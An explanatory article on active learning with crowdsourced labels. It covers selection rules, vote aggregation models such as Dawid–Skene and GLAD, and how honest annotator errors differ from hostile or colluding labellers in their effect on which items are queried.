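# Honest and hostile annotator errors in crowdsourced active learning, and the defences each calls for

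## How does active learning with a crowd work?

In active learning, a machine learning program picks the examples that people label for it. In passive learning, the ordinary alternative, people label items in bulk or at random and the program learns from whatever they produce. Letting the program pick is meant to save human labor. As Hanneke points out in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), a web crawler can collect millions of pages very quickly, but a person has to read each page to say whether it is a news article. Some labels take far longer. According to a figure quoted in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, which is nearly seven hours for one minute of talk.

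A program that skips uninformative items can therefore train a much more accurate classifier with the same number of labels. In a toy problem that Settles uses, with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, a classifier trained on 30 random points got 70% of the rest right, and one trained on 30 chosen points got 90%. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73%. But Hanneke notes that active learning has done worse than passive learning in some applications.

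The labels often come from a crowd, a large group of workers, usually strangers to one another, recruited through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowds label data cheaply and quickly, but they make mistakes. Most wrong labels are presumably honest errors, though an open platform also admits people who might mislabel on purpose.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a team wants a classifier that separates news from everything else, and has 10,000 web pages, 100 of them labelled. The other 9,900 form the pool. The team starts a round by training a model on the 100 labelled pages. The model then assigns every page in the pool a probability of being news, and a selection rule (also called an acquisition function) converts each probability into a score for how useful that page's label would be.

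The program takes the highest-scoring pages, say 20, and sends out queries. A query is a request for one label on one item from one annotator, so if three people label each page, the round takes 60 queries. The program then aggregates the answers, combining the three for each page into a single label. The 20 pages move from the pool to the labelled set, the model trains again on what are now 120 pages, and the next round begins. The loop runs until the money runs out or the accuracy stops rising.

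With a single annotator there is no aggregation step, and the program decides only which item to query next. *A review and experimental analysis of active learning over crowdsourced data* (Sayin, Krivosheev and colleagues, 2021) describes two more decisions that come with a crowd: how to combine the votes, and whether to spend the next query on a new item or on relabelling (getting another label for an item that already has one). The program also has to decide whom to ask. In the general scheme that Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) present in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, the program trains a second model alongside the classifier to estimate how well each annotator will answer each query, and it selects pairs of queries and annotators.

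### Choosing by uncertainty

The simplest and most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling: query the item whose label the current model is least able to predict. The usual measure is entropy. For an item x with possible labels y,

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the model's probability for label y and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label, and it is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly.

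Suppose the model gives three pages in the pool probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52 of being news. For the second page, the entropy is −(0.70 × log₂ 0.70 + 0.30 × log₂ 0.30), or about 0.88. For the first page it is 0.29, and for the third it is just under 1, the maximum for two classes, so the program queries the third page. With only two classes, the formula always picks the item whose probability is nearest 0.5. It is more useful when there are more classes, or when the label is complicated, such as a parse of a sentence.

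Uncertainty sampling has known weaknesses even with perfect labels. It can select an outlier that lies on the model's decision boundary but resembles nothing else in the pool, so its label would improve predictions for hardly any other items. Settles describes a common fix, which multiplies the uncertainty score by the item's average similarity to the rest of the pool. Uncertainty sampling also relies on the current model's probabilities, so it gives low scores to items in regions where the model is confident but wrong.

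### Choosing by disagreement

A second family of rules, which has the best-developed theory, keeps track of the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with every label so far. Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 describes each item, and the true rule is a cut-off, with everything above it positive and everything below it negative. If the program has a negative label at 30 and a positive label at 70, the version space consists of all the cut-offs between 30 and 70.

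Now consider an item at 85. Every surviving cut-off makes it positive, so the program can fill in the label without asking anyone. At 50 the survivors split, since some put the item above the line and some below. Items like that make up the region of disagreement. In the notation of *Activized Learning* (2011), with V for the version space,

DIS(V) = {x : some h₁ and h₂ in V have h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)},

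and the program requests a label if and only if the item falls in DIS(V). This is the CAL algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. If the answer at 50 is "positive", the version space shrinks to the cut-offs between 30 and 50, and the region of disagreement shrinks with it.

If the program can always query the midpoint, seven correct labels narrow a cut-off on the 0-to-100 scale to an interval less than one point wide. Labelling randomly chosen points would take about 200 labels to do as well on average. Such savings make active learning attractive, but they depend on the problem. Hanneke gives a case where they disappear. If the true rule labels points positive only inside some rectangle, and every label so far is negative, a tiny rectangle around any unlabelled point still fits the data. The region of disagreement then covers almost everything, and each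 further negative label removes only one point from it.

CAL permanently eliminates a classifier that disagrees with a single label, which is safe only if the label is right. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) explains that when labels are noisy, one inconsistent label is no longer enough to rule out a classifier. The program has to balance quick progress against the risk of permanently discarding the best classifier. Noise-tolerant successors, beginning with A² (for "agnostic active"), therefore judge each classifier by its error rate over many labels and keep those close to the best.

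Nobody can write down the version space of a large model. Query by committee is a practical substitute. It trains several models on the same labels, uses each to predict the label of every item in the pool, and queries the items on which the predictions differ most.

### From several answers to one label

Classical active learning assumes a single annotator who is always available and always right. Herde and colleagues express this as a probability of 1 that the annotator returns the true class, for every item and in every round.

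Crowd workers differ in knowledge and care, they tire, and they sometimes decline to answer. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired nine or ten people per dataset through the freelance platform Upwork and had each of them label 3,000 texts. Average accuracy was 74% on sorting news articles into four topics, 79% on sorting consumer complaints into six, and 57% on assigning film plots to one of four genres. Individual accuracy varied around those averages, typically by about 20 points on the news articles and more on the films. Workers left between 3% and 8% of the items blank.

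The obvious remedy is to ask several people and take the majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five annotators, the figure is 94%. But voting also amplifies a crowd's tendency to be wrong. If three independent annotators are each right only 40% of the time on a two-class task, the majority is right just 35% of the time.

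Majority vote also assumes that annotators are equally reliable and err independently, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Neither assumption holds in general. In the study by Totakura and colleagues, every annotator was wrong on 89 of the 3,000 news articles, so counting votes could not have produced the right topic for those articles.

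The one-coin model drops the assumption that annotators are equally reliable and gives each one a single accuracy p. An annotator gives the correct label with probability p and otherwise gives one of the wrong labels, each equally likely. With two equally common classes, Bayes's rule gives an annotator's vote the weight log(p / (1 − p)). An annotator with accuracy 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, while two annotators with accuracy 0.6 who agree have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. If the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the first is right with probability 0.8. An annotator with accuracy 0.5 gets no weight, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so the vote counts for the opposite label.

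A single accuracy still misses something. Some annotators err mostly in one direction, for instance by calling every doubtful page news. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met the problem in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true class. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two classes, here A and B, of which A makes up 20% of items and B 80%. Three annotators label one item:

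| Annotator | Chance of answering A if the truth is A | Chance of answering A if the truth is B | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | A |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | B |

The majority answer is A. To apply the model, multiply the share of each class by the chance of seeing these three answers if that class were the true one:

- For A: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
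- For B: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.11 for A and 0.89 for B, so the model chooses B although the majority answered A. This is partly because A is rare, but A would still get only 0.34 if the classes were equally common. Annotators 1 and 2 often answer A when the truth is B, whereas annotator 3 seldom misses a true A, so a B from annotator 3 is strong evidence for B.

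The Dawid–Skene method estimates these confusion matrices from the crowd's answers alone, using expectation maximisation (EM). EM starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator confuses one class with another. It then uses those estimates to compute new probabilities for the labels, as in the example, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The result may be only locally optimal, as Ibrahim and colleagues warn, so the starting guess matters. The method also needs a lot of data, which is a problem in active learning because the aim is to keep the number of labels small. With ten annotators and four classes, it has to estimate 120 separate error probabilities.

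The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the true class is fixed, so when several people share a misconception, it treats their agreement as further evidence that they are right. It also gives an annotator the same confusion matrix for every item in a class, so it cannot represent a mistake that people make on only one kind of item. The model also relies on the crowd's answers being, on the whole, positively correlated with the truth. A lone annotator who always lies does no harm, because the model can learn to invert the answers, but Passonneau and Carpenter note that with too many such annotators the model cannot separate truth from lies.

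### Trusted labels

A trusted label, which comes from a source the project takes to be correct, such as an expert, can anchor the estimates from outside. Researchers also call these gold labels, or golden queries when the learner pays for them one at a time. They are most often used to grade annotators. Totakura and colleagues set aside 500 of each dataset's 3,000 items, compared every worker's answers on them with the known correct ones, and used the resulting accuracies to set the cost of each worker's labels in their simulations.

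Grading workers precisely takes many trusted labels. If a worker gets 80 out of 100 test items right, their true accuracy could plausibly lie between 72% and 88%. The same score on 500 items narrows the range to about 76% to 84%. The project also has to decide which labels to trust, and it may decide badly. In sentiment analysis or medical diagnosis, experts disagree, and an item may have no single correct answer.

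### Why a wrong label counts twice

In passive learning, a wrong label affects the model only as a training example, because items are drawn at random regardless of earlier answers. In active learning, it can also change which items people label next, because the retrained model scores the whole pool to choose the next queries. The answers to those queries then influence the following round. The effect is especially direct in disagreement-based selection, where the labels define the version space and the version space determines which items are worth querying. If the program also estimates how reliable its annotators are, a wrong label can change which annotators it selects.

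Selection rules prefer highly uncertain items, which tend to attract more labelling errors than the rest, according to *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025). These items also have more influence on the model's decision boundary. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Al Forhad and Shi (2026) compared a neural network trained on actively chosen items with one trained on random items. The actively trained network did better with clean labels but worse with a moderate rate of labelling errors.

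## How do honest errors differ from deliberate ones?

An honest error is a wrong label from someone who is not trying to change the model. A hostile annotator chooses labels to damage or steer the model. Some crowd workers fit neither description neatly. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2018) attributes poor crowd labels to overstated qualifications, lack of motivation, haste and deliberate vandalism. The vandals are hostile, but a worker who lied about being qualified may still be labelling as well as they can, and a worker in a hurry may have no interest in the model.

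A label does not record the annotator's motive, so motive affects the learner only through the pattern of errors it produces. Besides intent, that pattern depends on whether annotators err independently, whether their errors depend on the item, whether they adapt to the learner's behaviour, and how much they know about the learner.

### Five properties of an error

In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) distinguish targeted attacks, which push particular items into a class the attacker chooses, from indiscriminate attacks, which aim only to cause wrong decisions. For example, a seller might want a classifier to accept fake reviews of one product, while a vandal might not care which errors it makes.

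Independence fails when one annotator's mistake makes the same mistake by another more likely. The majority of five annotators with 80% accuracy is right 94% of the time only if they err independently. If three of the five submit one person's answers, those answers always win the vote, and the majority's accuracy drops to 80%. The drop is the same whether the three are lazy or malicious. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) points out that hostile annotators who act independently fit the one-coin model as ordinary workers with low skill. Most methods for inferring true labels assume independent workers and are vulnerable to collusion, according to Song, Liu and Zhang in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*. Annotators can also make the same mistake without any contact, because the same item misleads them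 all.

Some errors depend on the item, while others, such as a slip of the mouse, can spoil any label. Many people who label the rest of the pool well will mistake a satirical article for news if it is laid out like a newspaper story. An attacker's errors can also depend on the item, for instance if they mislabel only pages that mention one company.

Hostile annotators can adapt, meaning that they can change their answers in response to the model's current state. Honest annotators get tired or improve with practice, but they do not change their errors to suit the model. Miller and colleagues call an attack reactive if it exploits knowledge of a defence already in place, as when an annotator recognises the test questions and answers only those correctly.

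That kind of attack requires knowledge of the learner. Attackers range from white-box ones, who know the classifier and every defence around it, to black-box ones, who know nothing about the classifier but can send it inputs and observe the outputs. In active learning, the learner queries the annotator instead, and under uncertainty sampling those queries reveal which items the model is unsure about.

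### Where the common cases fall

| Case | Intent | Independent of other annotators? | Depends on the item? | Adapts to the learner? | Knowledge of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Honest | Yes | No | No | None needed |
| Low skill | Honest | Mostly | Somewhat | No | None needed |
| Hard items | Honest | Yes, once difficulty is taken into account | Yes | No | None needed |
| Shared bias | Honest | No | Yes | No | None needed |
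| Legitimate disagreement | Honest | Partly: people with similar views agree | Yes | No | None needed |
| Low-effort answering for pay | Deliberate, aimed at the pay | Yes, unless people use the same shortcut | Hardly | Only to quality checks | At most, of the checks |
| Copying without hostile intent | Deliberate, aimed at the pay | No | As far as the copied answers do | Only to quality checks | At most, of the checks |
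| Label flipping | Usually hostile | Often | No | No | None needed |
| Coordinated lying behind mostly correct answers | Hostile | No | Yes, on chosen targets | Possibly | Anything from none to full |

Low-effort answering is the clearest example of errors that are hard to class as honest or hostile. The workers know their labels are careless, so the errors are not honest mistakes, but the workers gain nothing from a bad model. If they click at random, their labels resemble those of people with no skill. If they all pick the first option on the screen, their errors are correlated, as they would be under a shared bias.

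Copying for pay is also deliberate without being hostile. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, studied 123 people who had rated products from 1 to 10 for an e-commerce company. Of these, 36 later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven members. The researchers describe a pattern in which one member does the ratings and the rest copy them, with small changes to avoid detection. The copiers did not care what the ratings were, but in an eleven-member group one person's opinion is counted eleven times. Compared with counting each group as a single rater, the copying moved the average by 5.3% or more on at least half of the 20 rating tasks, and by nearly 18% on one.

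KhudaBukhsh and colleagues expect that people who collude to promote or discredit a product will rate most products close to the average and give extreme ratings only to their few targets. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence of good faith. An annotator who labels 1,000 pages and lies about the 20 that mention one company can still be 98% accurate.

On subjective questions there may be no error to classify. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) covers tasks such as recognising hate speech and judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In one of its datasets, 172 people judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received about 73 judgments. Taking the majority answer as the truth treats everyone else as mistaken and can exclude minority views. The alternative is to train the model on the share of annotators who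 chose each answer. A project team has to choose between these approaches before it can say that an annotator is wrong.

### Ability and difficulty

Researchers have turned most of these cases into formulas. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced one of the best-known models in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). They named it GLAD, for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. For two classes, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

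P(L_ij = Z_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j)),

where L_ij is the label given and Z_j is the true one. The parameter α_i is the annotator's ability and can be any number, positive or negative. The parameter β_j is always positive, and 1/β_j is the item's difficulty. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on a much harder item with β = 0.1. At α = 0 the annotator is guessing.

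An annotator with ability α = −2 is right only 12% of the time on the easier item, because they can tell the classes apart but give the opposite answer. Whitehill and colleagues call any annotator with negative ability adversarial, whether the cause is malice or "a consistent misunderstanding". Someone who misreads the instructions and swaps the classes has the same α as someone who flips every label on purpose.

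Flipped labels do GLAD little harm. In one test, 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were of the "enjoyment" type, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's combined labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, against 72% for majority vote. The researchers then added up to 750 simulated labels that tended to be the opposite of the truth. Majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, but GLAD's held up because it assigned negative ability scores to the simulated workers who gave these labels and reversed their answers.

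Like the Dawid–Skene model, GLAD assumes the crowd is right on the whole, because the labels alone cannot show which annotators are telling the truth. If the two classes are equally common, changing the sign of every ability and swapping every true label leaves the probability of the observed answers unchanged. Whitehill and colleagues choose between these two solutions with a prior, a starting assumption that abilities average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 84% of annotators above zero. GLAD also cannot represent an honest error that most competent annotators make, such as mislabelling a satirical page, because its formula gives anyone with positive ability a better than even chance of being right, whatever the value of β.

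### Separating skill from intention

With more than two possible answers, being hostile is no longer the same as inverting the label, because the liar has several wrong answers to choose from. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*, therefore give each worker both a skill level d and an intention, honest or adversarial. The probability that the worker can solve an item of difficulty t is

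s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(d − t))),

where a controls how sharply the worker's chances rise as skill overtakes difficulty. When d = t, s is one half. With K possible answers, the model gives these probabilities:

| Worker | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | s + (1 − s)/K | (1 − s)/K |
| Simple adversary | (1 − s)/K | (1 − s)/K + s/(K − 1) |

In Kurve and colleagues' model, honest and adversarial workers both guess when they cannot solve an item. When they can, the honest worker gives the right answer and the adversary picks a wrong one at random. If there are five possible answers and workers can solve an item with probability s = 0.9, the honest worker is right 92% of the time and the adversary 2%. At s = 0.1, the figures are 28% and 18%. As s approaches zero, both approach 20%, and intention makes no difference. The model treats spammers, who answer everything at random,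 as workers with s near zero, so low effort appears as extremely low skill.

They also describe a more evasive adversary, who answers easy items correctly, lies on harder ones that are still within the adversary's skill, and guesses on the rest. This comes closer to using a good record to hide lies, but the experiments cover only the simple kind of adversary.

In those experiments, Kurve and colleagues had crowds of 100 automated classifiers, each standing in for a worker, sort handwritten digits into five classes in batches of 100. In the least accurate crowd, taking the most popular answer got about 24 items wrong per batch. Replacing 10% of the workers with simple adversaries raised that to 45, but surprisingly lowered the skill-and-intention model's errors from 9.4 to 5.2. A skilled adversary reliably avoids the right answer, so once the model has identified such a worker, each answer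 they give rules out one possibility. The test favours the model, since the adversaries' answers came from its own formula, and a real attacker has no reason to be so consistent. Kurve and colleagues left collusion to future work, but warned that a group submitting the same wrong answer might severely harm methods that have no known answers to check against.

### When the error depends on the item

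A more general model of honest error gives each item its own error rate. Let η(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator mislabels item x. Slips make η the same for every item. On a two-class task, η(x) rises towards one half for hard items, where annotators are guessing and extra votes add little. Shared bias raises it above one half, where majority voting makes the error more likely. At η(x) = 0.6, the majority vote of 101 independent annotators is wrong about 98% of the time.

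In Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify images of galaxies, nobody was trying to corrupt the catalogue, but the volunteers still made systematic errors. *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) analysed 2.5 million answers from 46,000 volunteers, who had sorted 91,000 objects into smooth galaxies, disk galaxies and artifacts. On 23% of the objects, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer. Experts had already linked the errors to three measurable features of the images, one of them the size of the galaxy.

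GLAD's difficulty parameter can show that an item is likely to attract mistakes, but it does not show which mistake. Kamar and colleagues instead let the confusion matrix vary from item to item. For an item with features x whose true class is c, the probabilities of the possible answers are

π_c(x) = softmax(xΩ_c + ε_c).

Here ε_c holds a baseline score for each answer, and Ω_c is a table of weights for how much each feature raises or lowers each score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose that for a truly smooth galaxy the baseline scores are 1 for "smooth" and 0 for "disk", ignoring artifacts. Volunteers then answer "smooth" 73% of the time. If some feature of the image adds 2 to the score for "disk", the same volunteers answer "smooth" only 27% of the time, so most of their answers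 are wrong.

The whole crowd shares this matrix. The fullest version of the model also gives each volunteer a personal matrix that does not depend on the item, and takes a weighted average of the two. For volunteers with few answers, the model relies mostly on the shared matrix. In one run on 1,000 objects, Kamar and colleagues supplied the reference answers for half and tested on the other half. Majority vote was right 76% of the time, and the model was right 94% of the time. The model needed the reference answers because it finds the crowd's bias by comparing them with the crowd's answers.

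### Assuming nothing about the attacker

Each of these models assumes a particular form of bad behaviour, and an attacker can choose another. A second approach makes assumptions only about the good annotators and allows the bad ones to do anything. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a requester who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection. A fraction ρ of the annotators, which can be less than one half, are reliable, but the requester does not know which ones. The others may collude, and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

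The method looks for large groups of annotators who rank the items alike. Reliable annotators should form one such group, but there may be others. If most of the crowd is hostile, a group of liars can rate the items just as honest annotators would if the items were shuffled, and nothing in the ratings shows which group is honest. The requester therefore has to rate a few items personally. To select a fraction q of the items whose average quality is within ε of the true best, each annotator has to rate a number of items proportional to 1/(qρ³ε⁴), where ρ is the fraction of annotators who are reliable. The requester has to rate a number roughly proportional to 1/(qε²). When there are as many items as annotators, neither number grows with the size of the crowd. However, halving ρ multiplies each annotator's work by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by sixteen.

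Other work falls between the two traditions. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) lets almost half of the workers make errors that depend on the item and are correlated in any way, while the rest follow the one-coin model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) requires more than K² honest annotators who follow the Dawid–Skene model, where K is the number of classes. With three classes, at least ten annotators must be honest, and in principle all the others can be hostile. But it assumes that the hostile annotators see the items and do not react to the honest annotators' answers.

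Choosing between the traditions is partly a matter of deciding what to do with bad labels. A statistical model can estimate each annotator's weaknesses and extract information from almost everyone, including people who invert their answers, with few or no trusted labels. But its estimates are only as good as its assumptions about the crowd, which a hostile annotator has every reason to violate. Worst-case methods keep their guarantees even against attacks that nobody has thought of. In return, they need more labels, along with either a limit on the number of bad annotators or some judgments from the requester, and their caution is unnecessary if the crowd is merely careless.

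Neither tradition escapes the need for honest annotators who are right on average. Steinhardt and colleagues state the requirement precisely. Let r(x) be the requester's own rating of item x and A_i(x) the average rating that reliable annotator i would give it. Whenever the requester rates x at least as high as y,

r(x) − r(y) ≤ L · (A_i(x) − A_i(y)) + ε₀,

where L and ε₀ are constants that set how loosely the annotator may follow the requester. An annotator who matches the requester's yes-or-no judgment 60% of the time on every item passes, with L = 5 and ε₀ = 0. That is a low bar, and Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that annotators who miss it deserve to be called reliable. But careful, well-meaning people will miss it if they consistently rate convincing satire above dull but genuine news. The theory then has to count them among the annotators who may do anything. If most of the crowd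 shares the bias, the same reclassification breaks Kleindessner and Awasthi's condition, because more than half of the workers now depart from the one-coin model although none of them is hostile.

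## What does each kind of error do to the choice of queries?

A search for a cut-off shows the differences on a small scale. A pool holds 1,024 items, numbered in order from 1 to 1,024. Items up to the cut-off are negative and items above it are positive. The cut-off can be any of the 1,024 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The true cut-off is 256, so the first quarter of the pool is negative.

An active learner can find the cut-off by bisection, querying the middle item of the remaining range each time. It starts with item 512. The correct label is positive, so the cut-off is below 512, which rules out half the positions. It then queries item 256, and the negative label leaves positions 256 to 511. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten correct answers leave one position.

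### Independent errors

If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong and each item gets one label, all the answers in a ten-query bisection search are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Bisection never rechecks the ranges it discards, so a single wrong answer rules out the true cut-off, and about two searches in three end in the wrong place.

Majority voting fixes most of this. If five annotators label each item, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and all ten majorities are right with probability 0.92, but the search needs 50 labels instead of ten. The probability that all ten majorities are right is 0.75 with three annotators per item and 0.97 with seven.

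The effect of a wrong answer depends on which query it answers. If only one of the ten answers is wrong, the search converges on the mislabelled item, because every later answer points back towards the true cut-off. The learner then misclassifies the items between the mislabelled item and the cut-off. An error on the first query makes it misclassify 25% of the pool, one on the third 12.5%, and one on the tenth a single item. The second query is an exception because item 256 lies right at the cut-off, so mislabelling it also leads to only one misclassified item. Averaged over the ten queries, one error makes the learner misclassify 5% of the pool.

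### A bias that everyone shares

Now suppose the annotators are perfectly consistent but all place the boundary 40 positions too high, so that they label items 257 to 296 negative. The search ends at 296 and misclassifies those 40 items, or 3.9% of the pool, whether one person or a hundred people label each item. If the annotators also make independent slips 10% of the time, taking five votes per item makes this wrong result more likely, raising the chance of ending at exactly 296 from 0.35 to 0.92.

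The learner receives only two wrong labels in this search, for items 288 and 296. The first moves the remaining range away from the true cut-off, and the learner then queries only items between 296 and 304. It never queries the other 38 items that the crowd would mislabel. All ten answers are consistent with a cut-off of 296, so they give no sign of an error.

### A single lie

In the last version of the search, the annotators have no bias, but a hostile one answers the first query and labels item 512 negative. The learner discards every position below 512, including the true one, and queries item 768 next. The remaining annotators are honest and make no mistakes. They label item 768 positive, then 640, then 576, and the search continues down to 512, where it stops. The learner misclassifies items 257 to 512, a quarter of the pool.

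| Case | Items queried, in order | Wrong answers | Final cut-off | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 512, 256, 384, 320, 288, 272, 264, 260, 258, 257 | 0 | 256 | 0% |
| Shared bias of 40 positions | 512, 256, 384, 320, 288, 304, 296, 300, 298, 297 | 2 | 296 | 3.9% |
| One lie on the first query | 512, 768, 640, 576, 544, 528, 520, 516, 514, 513 | 1 | 512 | 25% |

The nine honest answers cannot correct the lie because none of them contradicts it. One correct label for any item from 257 to 511 would, but every position that is still possible makes those items negative, so the learner treats their labels as settled and queries other items.

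In passive learning, a lie about the same item has almost no effect. Suppose annotators label 100 random items, and the learner chooses the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels. About 25 of those items fall between 257 and 511. If someone flips the label of item 512, a cut-off at 512 contradicts about 25 correct labels, while one at 256 contradicts only the lie, so the learner stays near 256. A flipped label can still move the cut-off if it falls on one of the labelled items nearest the boundary, but labelled items are only about ten positions apart on average, so the shift is typically only 1% or 2% of the pool. The passive learner is protected because it has ten times as many labels in this example, a redundancy that bisection gives up in order to use fewer labels.

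An honest slip on item 512 would do as much damage as the lie, but the two differ in how often they happen. With 10% independent error, the first answer is wrong in one search out of ten, and taking five votes reduces this to fewer than one in 100. A hostile annotator who gets the first query can make the answer wrong every time. Against five votes, three colluding annotators can do the same with three false labels out of 50. A mistake about item 512 that most annotators share also has this effect.

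### Why noisy items keep attracting queries

Bisection queries an item because of its position, whereas uncertainty sampling queries an item because the model's probabilities are evenly spread. This can happen for two reasons. The model may have been trained on too few similar items (epistemic uncertainty), in which case a label will help. Or the labels may be close to random, however many the model has been trained on (aleatoric uncertainty).

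Suppose annotators split evenly over whether satirical pages are news. After 100 labels for such pages, a well-trained model gives the next one a probability of about 0.5, which correctly forecasts what an annotator will say but also has the highest possible entropy. A page about an unfamiliar sport might start at 0.5 too, but a few labels for similar pages would move its probability towards 0 or 1, and the page would drop down the list. The satirical pages stay at the top and keep using up queries.

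Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, tested how strong this attraction can be. ("Heteroskedastic" means some parts of the data are noisier than others.) They added images with random labels to two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), until the additions made up 80% of each pool. The added images were plain black, in one of 100 solid colours, or copies of real images from one class. Each selection rule started with 2,000 labelled images and chose 1,000 more in each of ten rounds.

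Two of the rules were forms of uncertainty sampling. Least confidence picks the items whose most likely class has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. On CIFAR-10 they compared with random selection as follows:

| Images with random labels | Random: clean share of picks, final accuracy | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
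| Black | 20%, 38% | 10%, 33% | 22%, 39% |
| Solid colours | 21%, 33% | 47%, 40% | 5%, 26% |
| Copies from one class | 18%, 32% | 11%, 27% | 11%, 30% |

Random selection picked about 20% clean images, matching the pool. In four of the six other cells, the uncertainty rules picked far fewer. The clearest exception is least confidence on solid colours, and the way the researchers built those images may explain it. Each colour's labels came from only three of the ten classes, so a model that had learned the pattern would give its top class a probability of about one third. A clean image that the model could not place might have a lower top probability, and least confidence would choose it first. Margin sampling favours solid colours because the gap between their top two classes is close to zero.

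SVHN gives stronger evidence than CIFAR-10, where least confidence was already about three points behind random selection without added noise. On SVHN, the difference was two points on clean data but grew to 24 with copies from one class, with random selection reaching 54% accuracy and least confidence 30%. However, pools that are four-fifths unlearnable are unusual. When Khosla and colleagues cut the unlearnable share to 20% on CIFAR-10 and added a training step that used the model's own confident predictions, random selection reached 57%, least confidence 55% and margin sampling 58%.

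They also offer a theoretical account, for a learner that trains on the examples where its loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) is highest. These are usually the examples it is least confident about. With enough data, and leaving out terms that shrink to zero, their bound is

true loss ≤ L_q − Q,

where L_q is the loss on the training examples, weighted towards the hardest, and Q is a correction for that weighting. If the labels are clean, Q cannot be negative, because the hardest examples have at least the average loss. Driving down L_q then drives down the true loss too. If many of the hardest examples have wrong labels, the model can fit those labels, so that its training loss falls although its predictions have not improved. Q can then be negative, and the bound no longer guarantees that more data will close the gap.

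### When errors rise with difficulty

Real annotators seldom guess on one kind of item and label everything else perfectly. A more common assumption is that their errors increase gradually as items get harder. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* builds this into a noise function ε(a, e), the probability of a wrong label from an annotator of accuracy a on an item for which the model's entropy is e. The function can take any form that decreases with a and increases with e.

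Under the condition on e, items that are hard for the model are also hard for people. This is plausible for a well-trained model, but less so early on. In the paper's main application, a manufacturer's technicians sort warranty claims into categories. A claim might confuse the classifier because it is ambiguous, or because it describes a fault that any technician would recognise but that is not yet in the training data. Technicians are likely to mislabel only the ambiguous claim.

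If errors do cluster around uncertain items, they could hurt active learning in two ways. The learner might collect more wrong labels than it would from random items, or each wrong label might do more damage because of where it falls. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tried to separate these effects using three two-class datasets, covering breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. A logistic regression classifier started with 20 correct labels, then acquired 100 labels from a pool, either at random or by margin sampling. Uy flipped between 0% and 30% of the pool's labels and repeated each run with 100 random seeds. In one condition, every label was equally likely to flip. In the other, labels were more likely to flip on items that were hard for a separate model to classify.

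With clean labels, margin sampling led on all three datasets by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) over the whole run. On the tumour data, concentrating the errors on hard items reduced this lead by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than spreading them evenly did, at every error rate from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no reliable difference between the two error patterns on the other two datasets. Margin sampling kept an average lead over the run on all three datasets, even at 30% noise.

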